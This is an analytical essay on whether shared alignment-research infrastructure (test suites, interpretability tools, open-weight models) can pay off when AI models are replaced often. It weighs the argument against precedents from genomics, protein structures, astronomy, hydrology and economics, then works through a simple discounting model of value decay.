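# Stationary and moving research targets and the payoff of shared research infrastructure

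## The argument that infrastructure pays only when its target stays the same

Shared research infrastructure is data, instruments, tests or software built once for many researchers to use. It tends to be expensive, and its builders rarely profit from it, so governments and philanthropies usually pay. When funders ask what the money will buy, supporters often point to the human genome sequence, the Protein Data Bank and the big astronomical surveys, which cost a great deal but which scientists went on using for decades. Researchers who want shared infrastructure for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, can make the same argument.

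A critic could reply that shared infrastructure is worth funding only when its target, the thing in the world that the research is about, is stationary. A target is stationary if its recorded properties stay the same for as long as people use the record. The human genome, the shapes of proteins and the positions of galaxies are much the same today as when someone first recorded them, whereas developers replace AI systems every few months. The critic concludes that the famous successes of shared infrastructure give a funder no evidence about AI.

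### The three precedents

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and took thirteen years to work out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. Universities in six countries did the sequencing, and under an agreement called the Bermuda Accord they put their data into public databases within 24 hours of producing it. Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, puts the cost to the US Congress at $3.8 billion and the economic impact at $796 billion, and gives the return as more than 141 to 1. (Those two figures would make it about 209 to 1, so the ratio presumably rests on some other measure of cost. Impact totals of this kind also tend to include activity that would have happened anyway.)

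The Protein Data Bank is an open archive where researchers deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules that they have determined by experiment. Chou (2025), in *From systems operators to systems architects*, says it took fifty years and tens of billions of dollars to build. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* cites an expert estimate that recreating it would cost $15 billion. Its most famous use is AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein shapes that the AI company DeepMind trained on the Bank's structures. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. Hardly anyone who deposited a structure in the 1970s can have had that use in mind.

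An astronomical survey works in a similar way. A telescope systematically photographs a large part of the sky, rather than only the objects individual astronomers request, and the survey team publishes the images with a catalogue of positions, colours and brightnesses. Other astronomers then search the catalogue for years, often to answer questions the survey team never asked.

### What a funder of alignment would be buying

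Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend without causing harm or escaping human control. This is roughly the definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. Some researchers give a model prompts or tasks and study what it does. Others do interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likens the first approach to behavioural psychology and traces the second to neuroscience.

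Anyone examining a language model is mostly examining numbers. The model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of simple mathematical operations, and turns the result back into text. The numbers that govern those operations are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Because training sets the weights and nobody writes them by hand, even the developer cannot look at one and say what it is for. The developer normally freezes the weights after training. Under this usual practice, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes it, a deployed model learns nothing from its conversations.

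Shared infrastructure for studying such models already exists, including test suites and software. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, counts among its successes a set of biological-risk and cybersecurity tests that national AI safety institutes later adopted. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) presents a free library, NNsight, for studying what happens inside very large networks, and a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that runs researchers' experiments on models it hosts. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* explains that it would be prohibitively expensive for every scientist to run a separate copy of a large network. The US National Science Foundation put $9 million into launching the service.

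Models can be infrastructure too. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so that an unchanged copy stays available for study. The National Deep Inference Fabric's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, among the models the Fabric offers. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) calls for more open weights, pooled computing, and community databases that take heavy computation to build but could support many later analyses. The genome project followed the same reasoning, though the passage does not rely on that comparison.

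A model's weights do not change within one release, so it is about as stationary as an object of study can be. The next model generation, which replaces it in use, has different weights. The developer may have trained the old weights further or started again from random values, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Suppose a team has spent a year working out which internal patterns in the old model respond to attempts at deception. Someone then has to check whether any of those findings hold for the new model. A test suite is easier to reuse, because anyone can put the same questions to the new model. But the new model may answer nearly all of them correctly, and then researchers can no longer use the scores to tell models apart.

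Sometimes the old model disappears as well. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports an experiment on fifteen named models, with measurements taken between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August ten of the fifteen were gone, and nobody could run the study again as specified. Keeping copies of models solves this access problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), which tallies the models used in published biomedical papers, treats open-weight models separately because no vendor has set a date for retiring them. The critic's objection, however, is about how closely old models resemble new ones, which keeping copies does not change.

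### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Shared infrastructure earns back its cost over many years of reuse.
2. Reuse requires that what researchers recorded stays true of the target.
3. The human genome, proteins and the sky meet this condition.
4. AI systems do not.

So the genome, the Protein Data Bank and the sky surveys give a funder no reason to expect that shared alignment infrastructure will pay.

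No one seems to have published this argument in full. It combines claims made by different people, some of whom would probably dislike the conclusion.

Premise 1 comes from supporters of infrastructure. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding* describes the Protein Data Bank as a public good built over decades and urges funders to copy it in other fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sustaining Scientific Collections in the Age of AI* includes reuse in its definition of a scientific collection. Chou reports that funders now routinely ask, "What's the next Protein Data Bank?" Chou attributes the Bank's success to its size, its standard formats, its open data, a good spread of protein types, and the fact that crystallographers produced usable records as a by-product of routine work, but does not mention a stationary target. Perhaps Chou took it for granted,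 as a structural biologist easily might, or perhaps it mattered less than the critic supposes.

The closest published match for premises 2 and 4 is *Trans Humeanism*, a short post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher at an organisation called Groundless. Its subject is induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. Someone who counts white swans in a park and concludes that all swans are white assumes that the swans do not evolve during the count. Astronomers who predict sunrises similarly assume that the Solar System stays the same. The post argues that most AI safety work is inductive too: researchers study a system, establish some claim about it, and extend the claim to new inputs, later dates and other uses. But developers are deliberately changing these systems, so the conclusions hold only for a limited time. The post is about knowledge and guarantees, and does not discuss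 infrastructure or what to fund. Its author offers it as a quick sketch.

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) measured the pace of change by auditing 40 AI-model studies that appeared in the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study came out, and 35 of the 40 included a model family that already had a public successor. Only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so the counts don't describe the whole literature.

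Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them, and separated papers that used a model as a research tool from those that only mentioned it. The study defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter with each later release year. If that compounds, a model released three years after another lasts less than half as long. Trišović calls specialising in any single model "a depreciating investment". The estimate excludes models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models look shorter-lived than they are, though the result held under different minimum ages. A bigger limitation here is that the study measures how long scientists keep using a model rather than how long a discovery about it stays true of its successors.

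Iacono's paper also complicates premise 2 for the critic. An old result remains good evidence about the system researchers tested, but it applies to fewer other systems over time, and how fast this happens depends on the kind of result. A single new release can overturn a ranking of the best models, while a pattern in models' errors may persist even as their scores change. So whether a record "stays true of the target" depends on what the target is. A record stays true of one particular model indefinitely, but it may soon stop being true of whatever model people are using this year. If the target is language models in general, researchers have to test whether the record still holds.

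The remaining premise is premise 3. *Trans Humeanism* uses swans and the Solar System as examples, and the critic extends the point to genomes, proteins and sky surveys. Whether all three stay the same is less clear than it sounds.

### What people have used the genome analogy for

The supporters' side of the disagreement is also a composite. In the fullest published comparison between the genome project and AI, Coral argues for international cooperation of the kind that produced the Bermuda Accord, large public investment, and an open, publicly supported language model for civic institutions, but not for alignment infrastructure. Coral even faults the US AI Safety Institute for confining itself to safety and risk. Coral also concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because AI has no "neat endpoint" at which the project could be declared complete. That is close to the critic's worry, which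 is about whether the work would stay useful once finished rather than when it would be finished.

The analogy has come up for interpretability too. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Roelof Botha suggests the parallel to Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, and Ho agrees that his team thinks about it a lot. They are comparing how biologists first learned to read DNA and then to edit it with what Goodfire hopes to do with neural networks. *Building big science from the bottom up*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses the genome project, telescopes and the physics laboratory CERN as models for AI safety research, but it focuses on whether governments or scientists should set the goals of such a project.

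People who ask for shared interpretability infrastructure may cite a different precedent. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) asked the US government for sustained funding of the National Deep Inference Fabric. They compared interpretability to biochemistry, whose detailed knowledge of genes and molecules gave drug companies their mastery. Biohub's *Virtual Biology Initiative* does cite the genome project and the Protein Data Bank together, but in support of a new shared dataset about cells. The critic would have less to object to there, since cells do not change every few months as AI models do.

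### No support is not the same as no payoff

The four premises, if true, show that the genome and the other examples do not support spending on alignment infrastructure. Such spending could still pay off, and there may be other reasons for it. The AI Security Institute seems to take this view. In its funding announcement, it warns that methods that work for today's models may not work for future ones, which is roughly premise 4, and then reports 60 funded projects and a total of £27 million.

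There is a way to squeeze the harsher verdict out of the same list. Read premise 1 as saying that infrastructure can earn back its cost *only* over many years, and premise 2 as saying that an outdated record is useless. Add premise 4, and alignment infrastructure cannot pay. (Premise 3 has dropped out. On this reading the genome is irrelevant.)

But the strict form of premise 1 looks false. Infrastructure can also be worth building because it serves many people at once. If fifty laboratories each need to run experiments on a 405-billion-parameter model this year, and one service spares them fifty sets of hardware, they save money this year, whatever happens to the model next year. The strict form of premise 2 also fits some infrastructure poorly. A library like NNsight is software rather than a record of facts about a particular model, so its reuse depends on whether it still works on the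 next model, not on whether last year's findings are still true.

The milder conclusion still matters, because a funder who was persuaded mainly by the genome would have to either find another reason to pay or decline. The critic also takes a risk by pressing premise 3. If the genome, proteins or the sky turn out to have changed in ways that mattered, and the infrastructure was still worth funding, the precedents start to support the alignment researchers' case.

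Text retrieval and influenza surveillance test premise 1, because their organisers renew the infrastructure every year and each edition has little time to justify the work of building it. Premise 1 also depends on how much value a project can lose with each generation and still be worthwhile, which is partly a matter of arithmetic. Text retrieval, influenza surveillance, internet measurement and software security all test premise 2, because researchers in these fields built shared infrastructure for targets that kept changing. Premise 3 depends on how much genomes, proteins and the sky change over the decades in which people use the records. Premise 4 depends on how well findings and tools from one AI model work on another, how long tests and research software stay useful, and whether any of these would still work for systems built quite differently from today's.

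## What can stay the same in a research target, tested on the genome, proteins and the sky

Premise 3 of the objection is that the human genome, proteins and the sky stay the same. Premise 2 is that this is why people can keep using old records. Neither premise specifies what has to stay the same. Jupiter moves against the stars every night, but astronomers have never discarded old observations of it for that reason.

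### Objects, distributions and mechanisms

Statisticians have an exact definition of sameness over time for processes that generate a series of partly random values, such as the yearly flow of a river. Such a process is stationary if the joint probability distribution of its values at any set of times stays the same when all those times are shifted by any equal amount. The values themselves can still vary, as with repeated rolls of a die, which are stationary even though most rolls differ from the one before.

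A process that is not stationary can still contain a part that is. *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example Z = a + bz, where z is a stationary random series and a and b are ordinary functions of time. If a rises over time, Z is not stationary, but anyone who knows a and b can subtract a, divide by b, and apply the usual statistics to z.

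A research target can change or stay the same at three levels. The first is the individual object, such as one person's genome or a particular river this year. The second is the distribution of such objects, meaning how widely they vary and how common each kind is. The third is the mechanism, meaning the laws or processes that produce them. An object can change while the distribution stays the same, and the distribution can change while the mechanism stays the same.

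The state of the weather changes by the hour, but the physics behind it stays the same. Readings from 1985 are therefore still good examples of how one day's weather turns into the next, though on their own they don't show what tomorrow's weather will be. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has combined decades of old readings into ERA5, a global hourly record that goes back to 1940. DeepMind trained a forecasting system, GraphCast, on 39 years of it. In results published in 2023, GraphCast beat the Centre's own leading forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast used ERA5 much as AlphaFold used the Protein Data Bank, although the weather it predicts keeps changing.

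Weather records stop being true of the weather within hours, which by premise 2 should rule out reusing them.

### Dams and river gauges

Climate is the distribution of weather, and it is changing. This is a problem for water engineers, who design dams and levees using records of past floods. They fit a distribution to the yearly peaks, find the size of flood that has, say, a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and build to withstand it. The method assumes that floods in the next fifty years will follow the same distribution as those in the last fifty.

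In 2008 Milly and six co-authors wrote in *Science* that this stationarity was dead because climate change was altering rainfall, evaporation and river flow. Even small shifts matter. If the yearly chance of the design flood rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one in fifty years rises from about 40% to about 64%.

Matalas's *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* (2012) questioned whether stationarity was dead or even of secondary importance. Other hydrologists pointed out that a stationary process with a long memory can drift in one direction for decades and look like a trend. Milly and colleagues concede in their reply that observations alone may not be enough to rule this out. They instead use a stable mechanism, thermodynamics, to predict a changing distribution. A warmer atmosphere must change the water cycle, so planners should expect the shift before it can be confirmed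 from gauge records. Stationarity is therefore a bad assumption for a dam that has to last many decades, although the evidence for any particular river may still be weak.

A network of river gauges, unlike a dam, is research infrastructure. Hydrologists used to move gauges from time to time because they assumed a river's behaviour was fairly constant and they could learn more by measuring somewhere else. If rivers are changing, that was a mistake, because only a long unbroken record at one site can show the change. Milly and colleagues write, "In a nonstationary world, continuity of observations is critical." So the change that makes an old dam design less safe makes the old gauge more valuable, which Premise 2 does not allow for.

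### Drift, replacement and reaction

Rivers drift, changing gradually while remaining the same kind of thing. AI models mostly change by replacement, when a developer retires one model and puts another in its place. How much replacement harms research infrastructure depends on how closely the new object resembles the old one. Human genomes are so similar that doctors will still use the genome project's sequence to treat people born after all its DNA donors have died.

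Bacteria are a more extreme case. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, notes that in some strains one bacterium can grow within thirty hours into a population in which every letter of the genome has mutated thirty times. Microbiologists still manage to study bacteria by using what biologists have learned about mechanisms from species that change more slowly, such as fruit flies, and by growing pure cultures to keep track of a strain.

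A reactive target is harder because it changes when it is studied, measured or defended against. In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) calls one form of this the looping effect. Experts classify people, the classification changes how those people behave, and the experts then have to revise it.

Hacking's first example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared and a few psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. The early patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists had come to expect large numbers and to draw them out. They also settled on childhood sexual abuse as the cause, and patients then recovered memories of it. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for multiples as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he visited one. The label could not have caused all these changes alone.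 Hacking also lists the people classified, institutions (clinics, conferences, television talk shows), a body of supposed knowledge, and the experts who produced it. A survey of such patients from the early 1970s would have been a poor guide to those of the 1980s, and publishing it might have contributed to the change.

Economists met the same difficulty in their statistical models. They estimated from past data how, for instance, household spending responds to income, then used the estimate to predict what a new policy would do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that such relations result from people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, and that a new policy changes what people can reasonably expect.

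In the spending model that Lucas discusses, households spend a fraction k of what they think is their lasting income. They estimate it from past income, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each year further back. The value of λ depends on how much of the variation in their income has been temporary. If they discount next year's income by a factor β, an extra dollar today raises spending today by k(1 − βλ). With illustrative values of k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, households spend 47 cents of the extra dollar. If the government then starts sending out frequent one-off rebates, and the variance of the temporary swings in income grows tenfold relative to that of the lasting ones, sensible households pay less attention to the latest payment. λ rises to 0.8, and they spend only 22 cents. An economist who had correctly measured 47 cents over many years would predict more than twice the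 spending that the rebates produced.

Lucas distinguishes this from ordinary drift. Forecasters already allowed for drift by assuming the coefficients in their equations changed at random and by giving recent data more weight. That works well for short forecasts, and some coefficients probably do drift that way, for example as technology changes what factories can produce. But people react to policy systematically, and forecasters who treat those reactions as random will make large errors over longer periods. The mechanism in the example also stayed the same throughout, and the number changed because households applied the same rule to different circumstances.

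### Whether a field with a reactive target can accumulate knowledge

Kenneth Gergen drew the most pessimistic conclusion from people's reactions to research findings. *Social Psychology As History* (Gergen, 1973) argues that theories of social behaviour mostly reflect the period in which psychologists wrote them. People who learn of a finding may detect a judgement in it, use it to behave differently, or defy it because they dislike being predictable. Culture also changes for other reasons. *Crisis or Quandary in Social Psychology* (Berg, 1979), a review of the dispute, repeats one of Gergen's examples: the variables that predicted who would protest early in the Vietnam War differed sharply from those that predicted it later. On this view, social psychologists cannot accumulate lasting laws as physicists do, and a shared archive of their findings would mainly interest historians.

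Barry Schlenker replied in 1974 that Gergen was looking at the wrong level of abstraction. In Berg's account, Schlenker expected specific findings to vary but general processes, such as people's habit of judging themselves by comparison with others, to persist. A theory could take the form "if these conditions hold, people will do this", and the conditions could include historical circumstances and perhaps even the effect of publishing the theory. *Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"*, from 1975, similarly suggests that fairly stable processes may operate on an endless variety of social contents. The distinction between processes and contents is close to the one between a mechanism and the distribution of objects it produces.

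Gergen replied that general principles of this sort are too abstract to predict anything. *Social Psychology, Science And History* (Gergen, 1976) adds that a theory becomes untestable if its defenders keep attaching new conditions to it. Berg gives the example of a 1965 study that finds educated people are less authoritarian and a 1985 study that finds no difference. History may have changed the relation, or the first study may have been wrong. Adding "under 1965 conditions" to the theory would fit either explanation, so the later result could not count against the theory.

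Berg concludes that no evidence could settle the matter in principle, because any process that has been stable so far might vary tomorrow, and any variation might have some hidden order. That seems right, but a funder doesn't need a law that holds for all time. A regularity that lasts twenty years can justify a lot of infrastructure, and researchers can retest it to see whether it still holds. Gergen's complaint about testability is the one worth keeping, because the claim that the underlying mechanism has stayed the same is easy to make but means little until someone states what would count against it.

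Philosophers who disagreed with Hacking pointed to non-human cases. Breeders selected tame wolves, the animals changed and people reclassified them as dogs, yet zoology survived. Laimann thinks both sides were wrong to argue about stability, because what matters is whether researchers understand the processes that produce change and stability. Dogs will probably look very different in 200 years, but this won't surprise biologists, who know how breeding works. By Hacking's account, changes in schizophrenia did surprise psychiatrists. They first regarded hearing voices as a minor symptom, made it a main criterion about thirty years later when nearly all patients reported it, and then played it down again as patients stopped reporting it. Slow change can mislead people too. Laimann suggests that if horses and birds reproduced as fast as bacteria, biologists might have discovered evolution much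 earlier.

The genome, proteins and the sky don't react to being studied. A gene, for example, doesn't change because a laboratory has sequenced it. Computer attackers are a reactive target because they adapt to new defences, and so, in a way, are AI models, because developers train them towards the tests used to measure them. The critic's precedents are therefore easier in this respect than many other targets, but they do change in other ways, and scientists have revised the records of them many times.

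### The genome

The genome project's scientists assembled its sequence from several anonymous donors, with about 70% coming from one man, so it is no single person's genome. A typical person differs from it at four to five million places, but those are a small part of roughly three billion letters, so the sequence was useful to everyone else. The distribution of human genomes also changes very slowly. A child is born with about 70 new mutations among the six billion letters inherited from both parents, and little more than one human generation has passed since the project began in 1990.

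The record has changed much faster than the DNA. The project's 2001 draft had about 150,000 gaps, and the version its scientists described in 2004 had 341. The Genome ReferenceConsortium, which maintains the standard sequence, issued major new versions in 2009 and 2013. Each one shifted the numbering, so the same gene had a different position in each version. Software can convert most positions from one version to another. Many clinical laboratories still stayed with the 2009 version for years after its successor came out, because switching meant rechecking their tests.

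In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the first complete sequence of a human genome. (The cells it used had no Y chromosome, so that sequence followed in 2023.) This filled in the last 8% or so, adding nearly 200 million letters and 1,956 predicted genes, of which 99 probably code for proteins. For nineteen years, biologists all over the world had relied on an incomplete sequence that the project declared finished in 2003. Human DNA had stayed the same in that time, but machines had become able to read much longer stretches of it at once, which made it possible to assemble the repetitive parts.

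Another correction concerned the distribution of human genomes. In 2023 the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium released a draft reference built from 47 people of varied ancestry. It contains 119 million letters that the 2013 reference lacks, most of them from places where people's genomes differ on a large scale. Using it cut errors in detecting small genetic variants by 34%. People had been using one biased composite genome to represent everyone's. The bias came from sampling too few people, so it would have existed even if human genomes had never changed.

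Doctors' interpretation of the sequence has been less durable than the sequence itself. In 2018 Mersch and colleagues reviewed the records of a commercial laboratory that had tested 1.45 million people for inherited cancer risk. The laboratory had since reclassified 7.7% of the variants it originally called uncertain, more than nine in ten of them as harmless or probably harmless. Only 0.7% of the variants it had called disease-causing or probably disease-causing moved to another category. Only the knowledge about the variants had changed, but the laboratory still had to send out nearly 60,000 amended reports.

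### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Many proteins change shape as they work, as haemoglobin does when it picks up oxygen. An entry in the Protein Data Bank therefore records one arrangement of a protein under one set of conditions, often with the protein packed into a crystal. The protein may have changed shape a fraction of a second later, but the entry remains true of the arrangement it records, and the protein will adopt that arrangement again under the same conditions.

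Some entries have been wrong. In 2006 the crystallographer Geoffrey Chang retracted three papers in *Science* because a home-made program had swapped two columns of data and inverted the structures. Since 2008 the Bank has required crystallographers to deposit their measurements along with the finished structure, which lets other people work out the structure again with newer software. The PDB-REDO project does this across the archive and improves the fit to the measurements for most entries. As with the genetic variants, the measurements have lasted better than the first interpretation of them.

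It is less clear whether the Bank covers the range of proteins. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) link 530,495 proteins to the Bank and find that fewer than 5% had any experimental structure before AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of AlphaFold. It seems odd that a system could learn from so small a sample to predict most of the other structures.

In *Black-box data*, Naef and Bronstein (2026) explain this by suggesting that natural proteins may reuse a limited number of folds, the overall arrangements into which chains settle, and that the Bank may already contain most of them. In 1992, with far fewer structures available, the biologist Cyrus Chothia had estimated that the great majority of proteins come from no more than a thousand families. When researchers later applied AlphaFold2 to known protein sequences on a large scale, it predicted only one new fold.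 But Naef and Bronstein acknowledge that a system trained on known folds may be bad at predicting unknown ones, which would produce the same result.

Better evidence comes from areas where the Bank's coverage is patchy. AlphaFold-style systems do worse at predicting how a protein binds to a drug or to another protein, and their accuracy there depends heavily on whether the training data included something similar. One set of 11,016 good structures of proteins bound to small molecules spans more than 500 protein families, yet over 45% of the structures come from just ten. The physics is the same in both cases, so the difference is probably due at least partly to coverage. Naef and Bronstein both work with Proxima, a company that generates new protein data, so they stand to benefit if coverage is the answer. If they are right, an archive is useful only when the mechanism is stable and the archive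 samples the range of cases well.

Only natural proteins have this limited range of folds. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory designed and made a protein, Top7, with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. Evolution will not add many folds in the lifetime of an archive, but engineers can add one whenever they manage to design it. All AI systems are designed, so the critic could reasonably say that their range has no such limit.

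The Bank's success has also changed what researchers deposit in it. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with other proteins, before and after its release. For a protein fully covered by good predictions, new deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the Bank rose by 64%. The number of first structures of previously unsolved proteins did not rise. More of the deposits showed new conformations and fewer showed new folds. Well-predicted proteins may differ from the others in ways that the statistical adjustments miss, but the pattern makes sense because a good prediction makes follow-up experiments cheaper. Researchers have changed which proteins they study, although the proteins themselves are the same, and the next AI system will therefore have a somewhat lopsided archive to learn from.

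### The sky

Distant galaxies move too little across the sky to matter for a catalogue, but nearby stars move noticeably. Barnard's Star moves about ten arcseconds a year, enough to cross the width of a full Moon in under two centuries, so an old position for it will be visibly wrong within a few years.

Astronomers deal with this by recording the motion. The 2022 catalogue from Gaia, a European space telescope, lists 1.8 billion objects. For nearly 1.5 billion of them, it gives a position at a stated date and the speed and direction of apparent motion, so anyone can calculate where the object is now. This known drift is the a in Z = a + bz, and users can remove it. The same release identifies about ten million objects that vary in brightness.

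Old records of the sky have sometimes been valuable because things changed, and newer telescopes cannot observe how the sky looked before. Harvard's observatory holds about half a million glass photographic plates that astronomers took between the 1880s and around 1990. In 1963 Maarten Schmidt worked out that 3C 273 was enormously bright and billions of light years away, which made it the first quasar anyone had recognised. Harlan Smith and Dorrit Hoffleit then used the Harvard plates to trace its brightness back to the 1880s and found that it had been varying all along. This implied that the light came from something small, because an object cannot brighten as a whole faster than light can cross it.

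For this to work, the plates have to be comparable. In 2016 Bradley Schaefer reported from the Harvard plates that another star, KIC 8462852, had faded by roughly 15% in a century. Michael Hippke and colleagues replied that changes in the telescopes and plates over that time could explain the apparent fading. To measure a changing target, researchers need an instrument that stayed the same, or at least good records of how it changed.

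The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile takes the study of change much further by photographing the southern sky every few nights for a planned ten years. Software subtracts an earlier reference image from each new one and, within about a minute, sends out an alert for anything that has moved, appeared or changed brightness. Its designers planned for up to ten million alerts a night. When the observatory released its first images in June 2025, about ten hours of observing had revealed 2,104 previously uncatalogued asteroids.

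An alert from the Rubin Observatory about an exploding star loses much of its value within days, because other telescopes need to look while the star is still bright. But the observatory finds the explosion by subtracting an earlier image from a new one, which works only because nearly everything else in the picture is where it was before. The physics of exploding stars is also the same from one to the next, so what astronomers learn from one explosion helps them with another.

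### How premise 2 has to change

Inheritance, protein folding and gravity work as they did when scientists began keeping these records, and the range of human genomes, natural proteins and stars has barely changed. Individual stars and proteins have moved a good deal, and scientists have repeatedly corrected the records, mostly because their instruments improved. The critic is right that something in the precedents stays the same and that a funder should ask whether AI has anything similar. But the stable part is mainly the mechanism and the range, and the four-premise argument includes neither.

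A version of premise 2 that fits the precedents would read:

2. Reuse requires a reliable way to get from what researchers recorded to what people now want to know.

If neither the mechanism nor the range has changed, and the records sample the range well, people can apply old records directly to new cases, as doctors do with the genome sequence and AlphaFold did with the Protein Data Bank. If something has changed and people understand how, they can correct for it, as astronomers do with Gaia's positions. Sometimes people want to know the past state itself, as with the Harvard plates and the river gauges.

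Under the new wording, premise 4 needs more support than the fact that developers replace AI models every few months, because people, bacteria and the weather get replaced too. The critic has to show either that new models fall outside the range of the old ones or that different mechanisms produce their behaviour, and also that researchers cannot correct for the difference. Supporters need to name the properties they expect to persist and test them on new models, much as internet researchers looked for invariants, which are properties of network traffic that hold as the network changes.

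Researchers in each of these cases also benefited from an underlying process that was either constant or understood. Protein folding stays the same, so AlphaFold could learn it from examples and DeepMind did not need a theory of it. Dog breeds change, but biologists understand breeding. Alignment researchers lack that benefit, because AI developers can change the architecture or training method between models, and researchers only partly understand how either one produces a model's behaviour.

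## A simple model of how infrastructure loses value as its target changes

Older infrastructure usually stays partly useful when a new generation of the target arrives, but Premise 2, even in its new wording, treats reuse as all or nothing. Some questions in a test suite may still distinguish between the newest AI models, and research software may run on them after a few weeks of repairs. A funder therefore needs to know how much usefulness remains after each new generation, and how that affects the value of the whole project.

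The calculation starts with three quantities. B is the value of the infrastructure in its first generation, including the later value of discoveries researchers make with it during that generation. The carry-over share, s, is the fraction of the infrastructure's usefulness that survives from one generation of the target to the next. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives one generation from now.

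The carry-over share measures usefulness rather than truth. If new models answer every question in a test correctly, s is close to zero, even though the answer key is as accurate as ever. For some findings and tools, researchers can estimate s by trying them on a second AI model.

### Adding up the generations

In the first generation the infrastructure yields B. In the second it yields sB, which is worth sdB today, and in the third it yields s²B, worth (sd)²B today. The total is

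V = B + sdB + (sd)²B + …

Multiplying every term by sd gives the same series without its first term. So sdV = V − B, and therefore

V = B/(1 − sd).

If the funder counts only the first N generations, the total is B(1 − (sd)^N)/(1 − sd).

Suppose a new generation arrives once a year and the funder discounts future benefits continuously at 5% a year. Then d = e^(−0.05), or about 0.951.

| Carry-over share | Total value with no end date | Total value over five generations |
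|---|---|---|
| 1 (stationary target) | 20.5B | 4.5B |
| 0.9 | about 7B | 3.8B |
| 0.5 | 1.9B | 1.9B |

If a project has no end date, losing 10% of its usefulness each year removes about two-thirds of its value. That supports the critic, because even a slow-moving target makes infrastructure worth much less than a fixed one would. But the total value never falls below B, even when nothing carries over from one year to the next. To break even, a project has to return about 5% of its building cost in the first year if s = 1, 14% if s = 0.9, and 52% if s = 0.5. Fast decay therefore rules out projects that recover their building cost slowly, but not those that recover it within a year or two.

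Shared computing services, which save their users money in the year they run, may be of the second kind. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities*, a review by Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), reports that the US government would have paid commercial firms two to three times what it paid universities for cloud computing and for support of a national computing network. The review relies heavily on studies by its own authors, several of whom work at university computing centres. B is harder to estimate for a dataset or a test, although economists have tried to do so for text retrieval tests.

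The length of a generation matters too. If new models arrive every six months and half the usefulness survives each release, the infrastructure is fully useful for only half a year, and its total value is a little over half what it would be with yearly releases.

### Stopping the clock after five years

A funder may have reasons to count only the next five years. By then, developers might have switched to quite different kinds of AI system, or governments and companies might have made the decisions that alignment research was supposed to inform.

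With no end date, infrastructure for a stationary target is worth nearly eleven times as much as infrastructure with s = 0.5, but over five generations it is worth only about 2.4 times as much. The gap shrinks because 78% of the stationary project's 20.5B arrives after the fifth year, compared with about 2% of the other project's 1.9B.

This is a problem for a critic who argues both that AI systems are unlike the genome and that AI moves too fast for long-term projects. If the second argument is true, the first matters less, because infrastructure for even a perfectly stationary target would have only five years to produce benefits.

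A short horizon lowers the value of every project, including alignment infrastructure, except those that would have expired by then anyway. With a carry-over share of s = 1 and no end date, a project that costs ten times its first-year value is a bargain, but over five years it loses money at any s. The Protein Data Bank would have looked like a poor investment on this basis, because its use in training AlphaFold came about fifty years after it began. Discounting at 5% reduces a benefit fifty years away to 8% of its value, and a five-year horizon excludes it entirely.

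Nobody will probably know the end date in advance, so a constant yearly risk may be more realistic than a fixed stop. If the infrastructure has a 20% chance each year of becoming permanently useless, we multiply d by 0.8. The totals become 4.2B, 3.2B and 1.6B, fairly close to the five-year figures.

### Paying to keep up

The managers of infrastructure can counter its decay by adding new questions to a test, repairing software or surveying the target again. The renewal cost, c, is what they must spend in each later generation to make the infrastructure fully current again.

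With renewal every generation, the infrastructure always yields B, for a total of B/(1 − d). The payments begin in the second generation and have a present cost of cd/(1 − d). Renewal beats leaving the infrastructure alone when

B/(1 − d) − cd/(1 − d) > B/(1 − sd),

which simplifies to

c < B(1 − s)/(1 − sd).

The right-hand side is the value of a single renewal. A renewal immediately restores a fraction 1 − s of the usefulness, and some of that gain carries over into each later generation.

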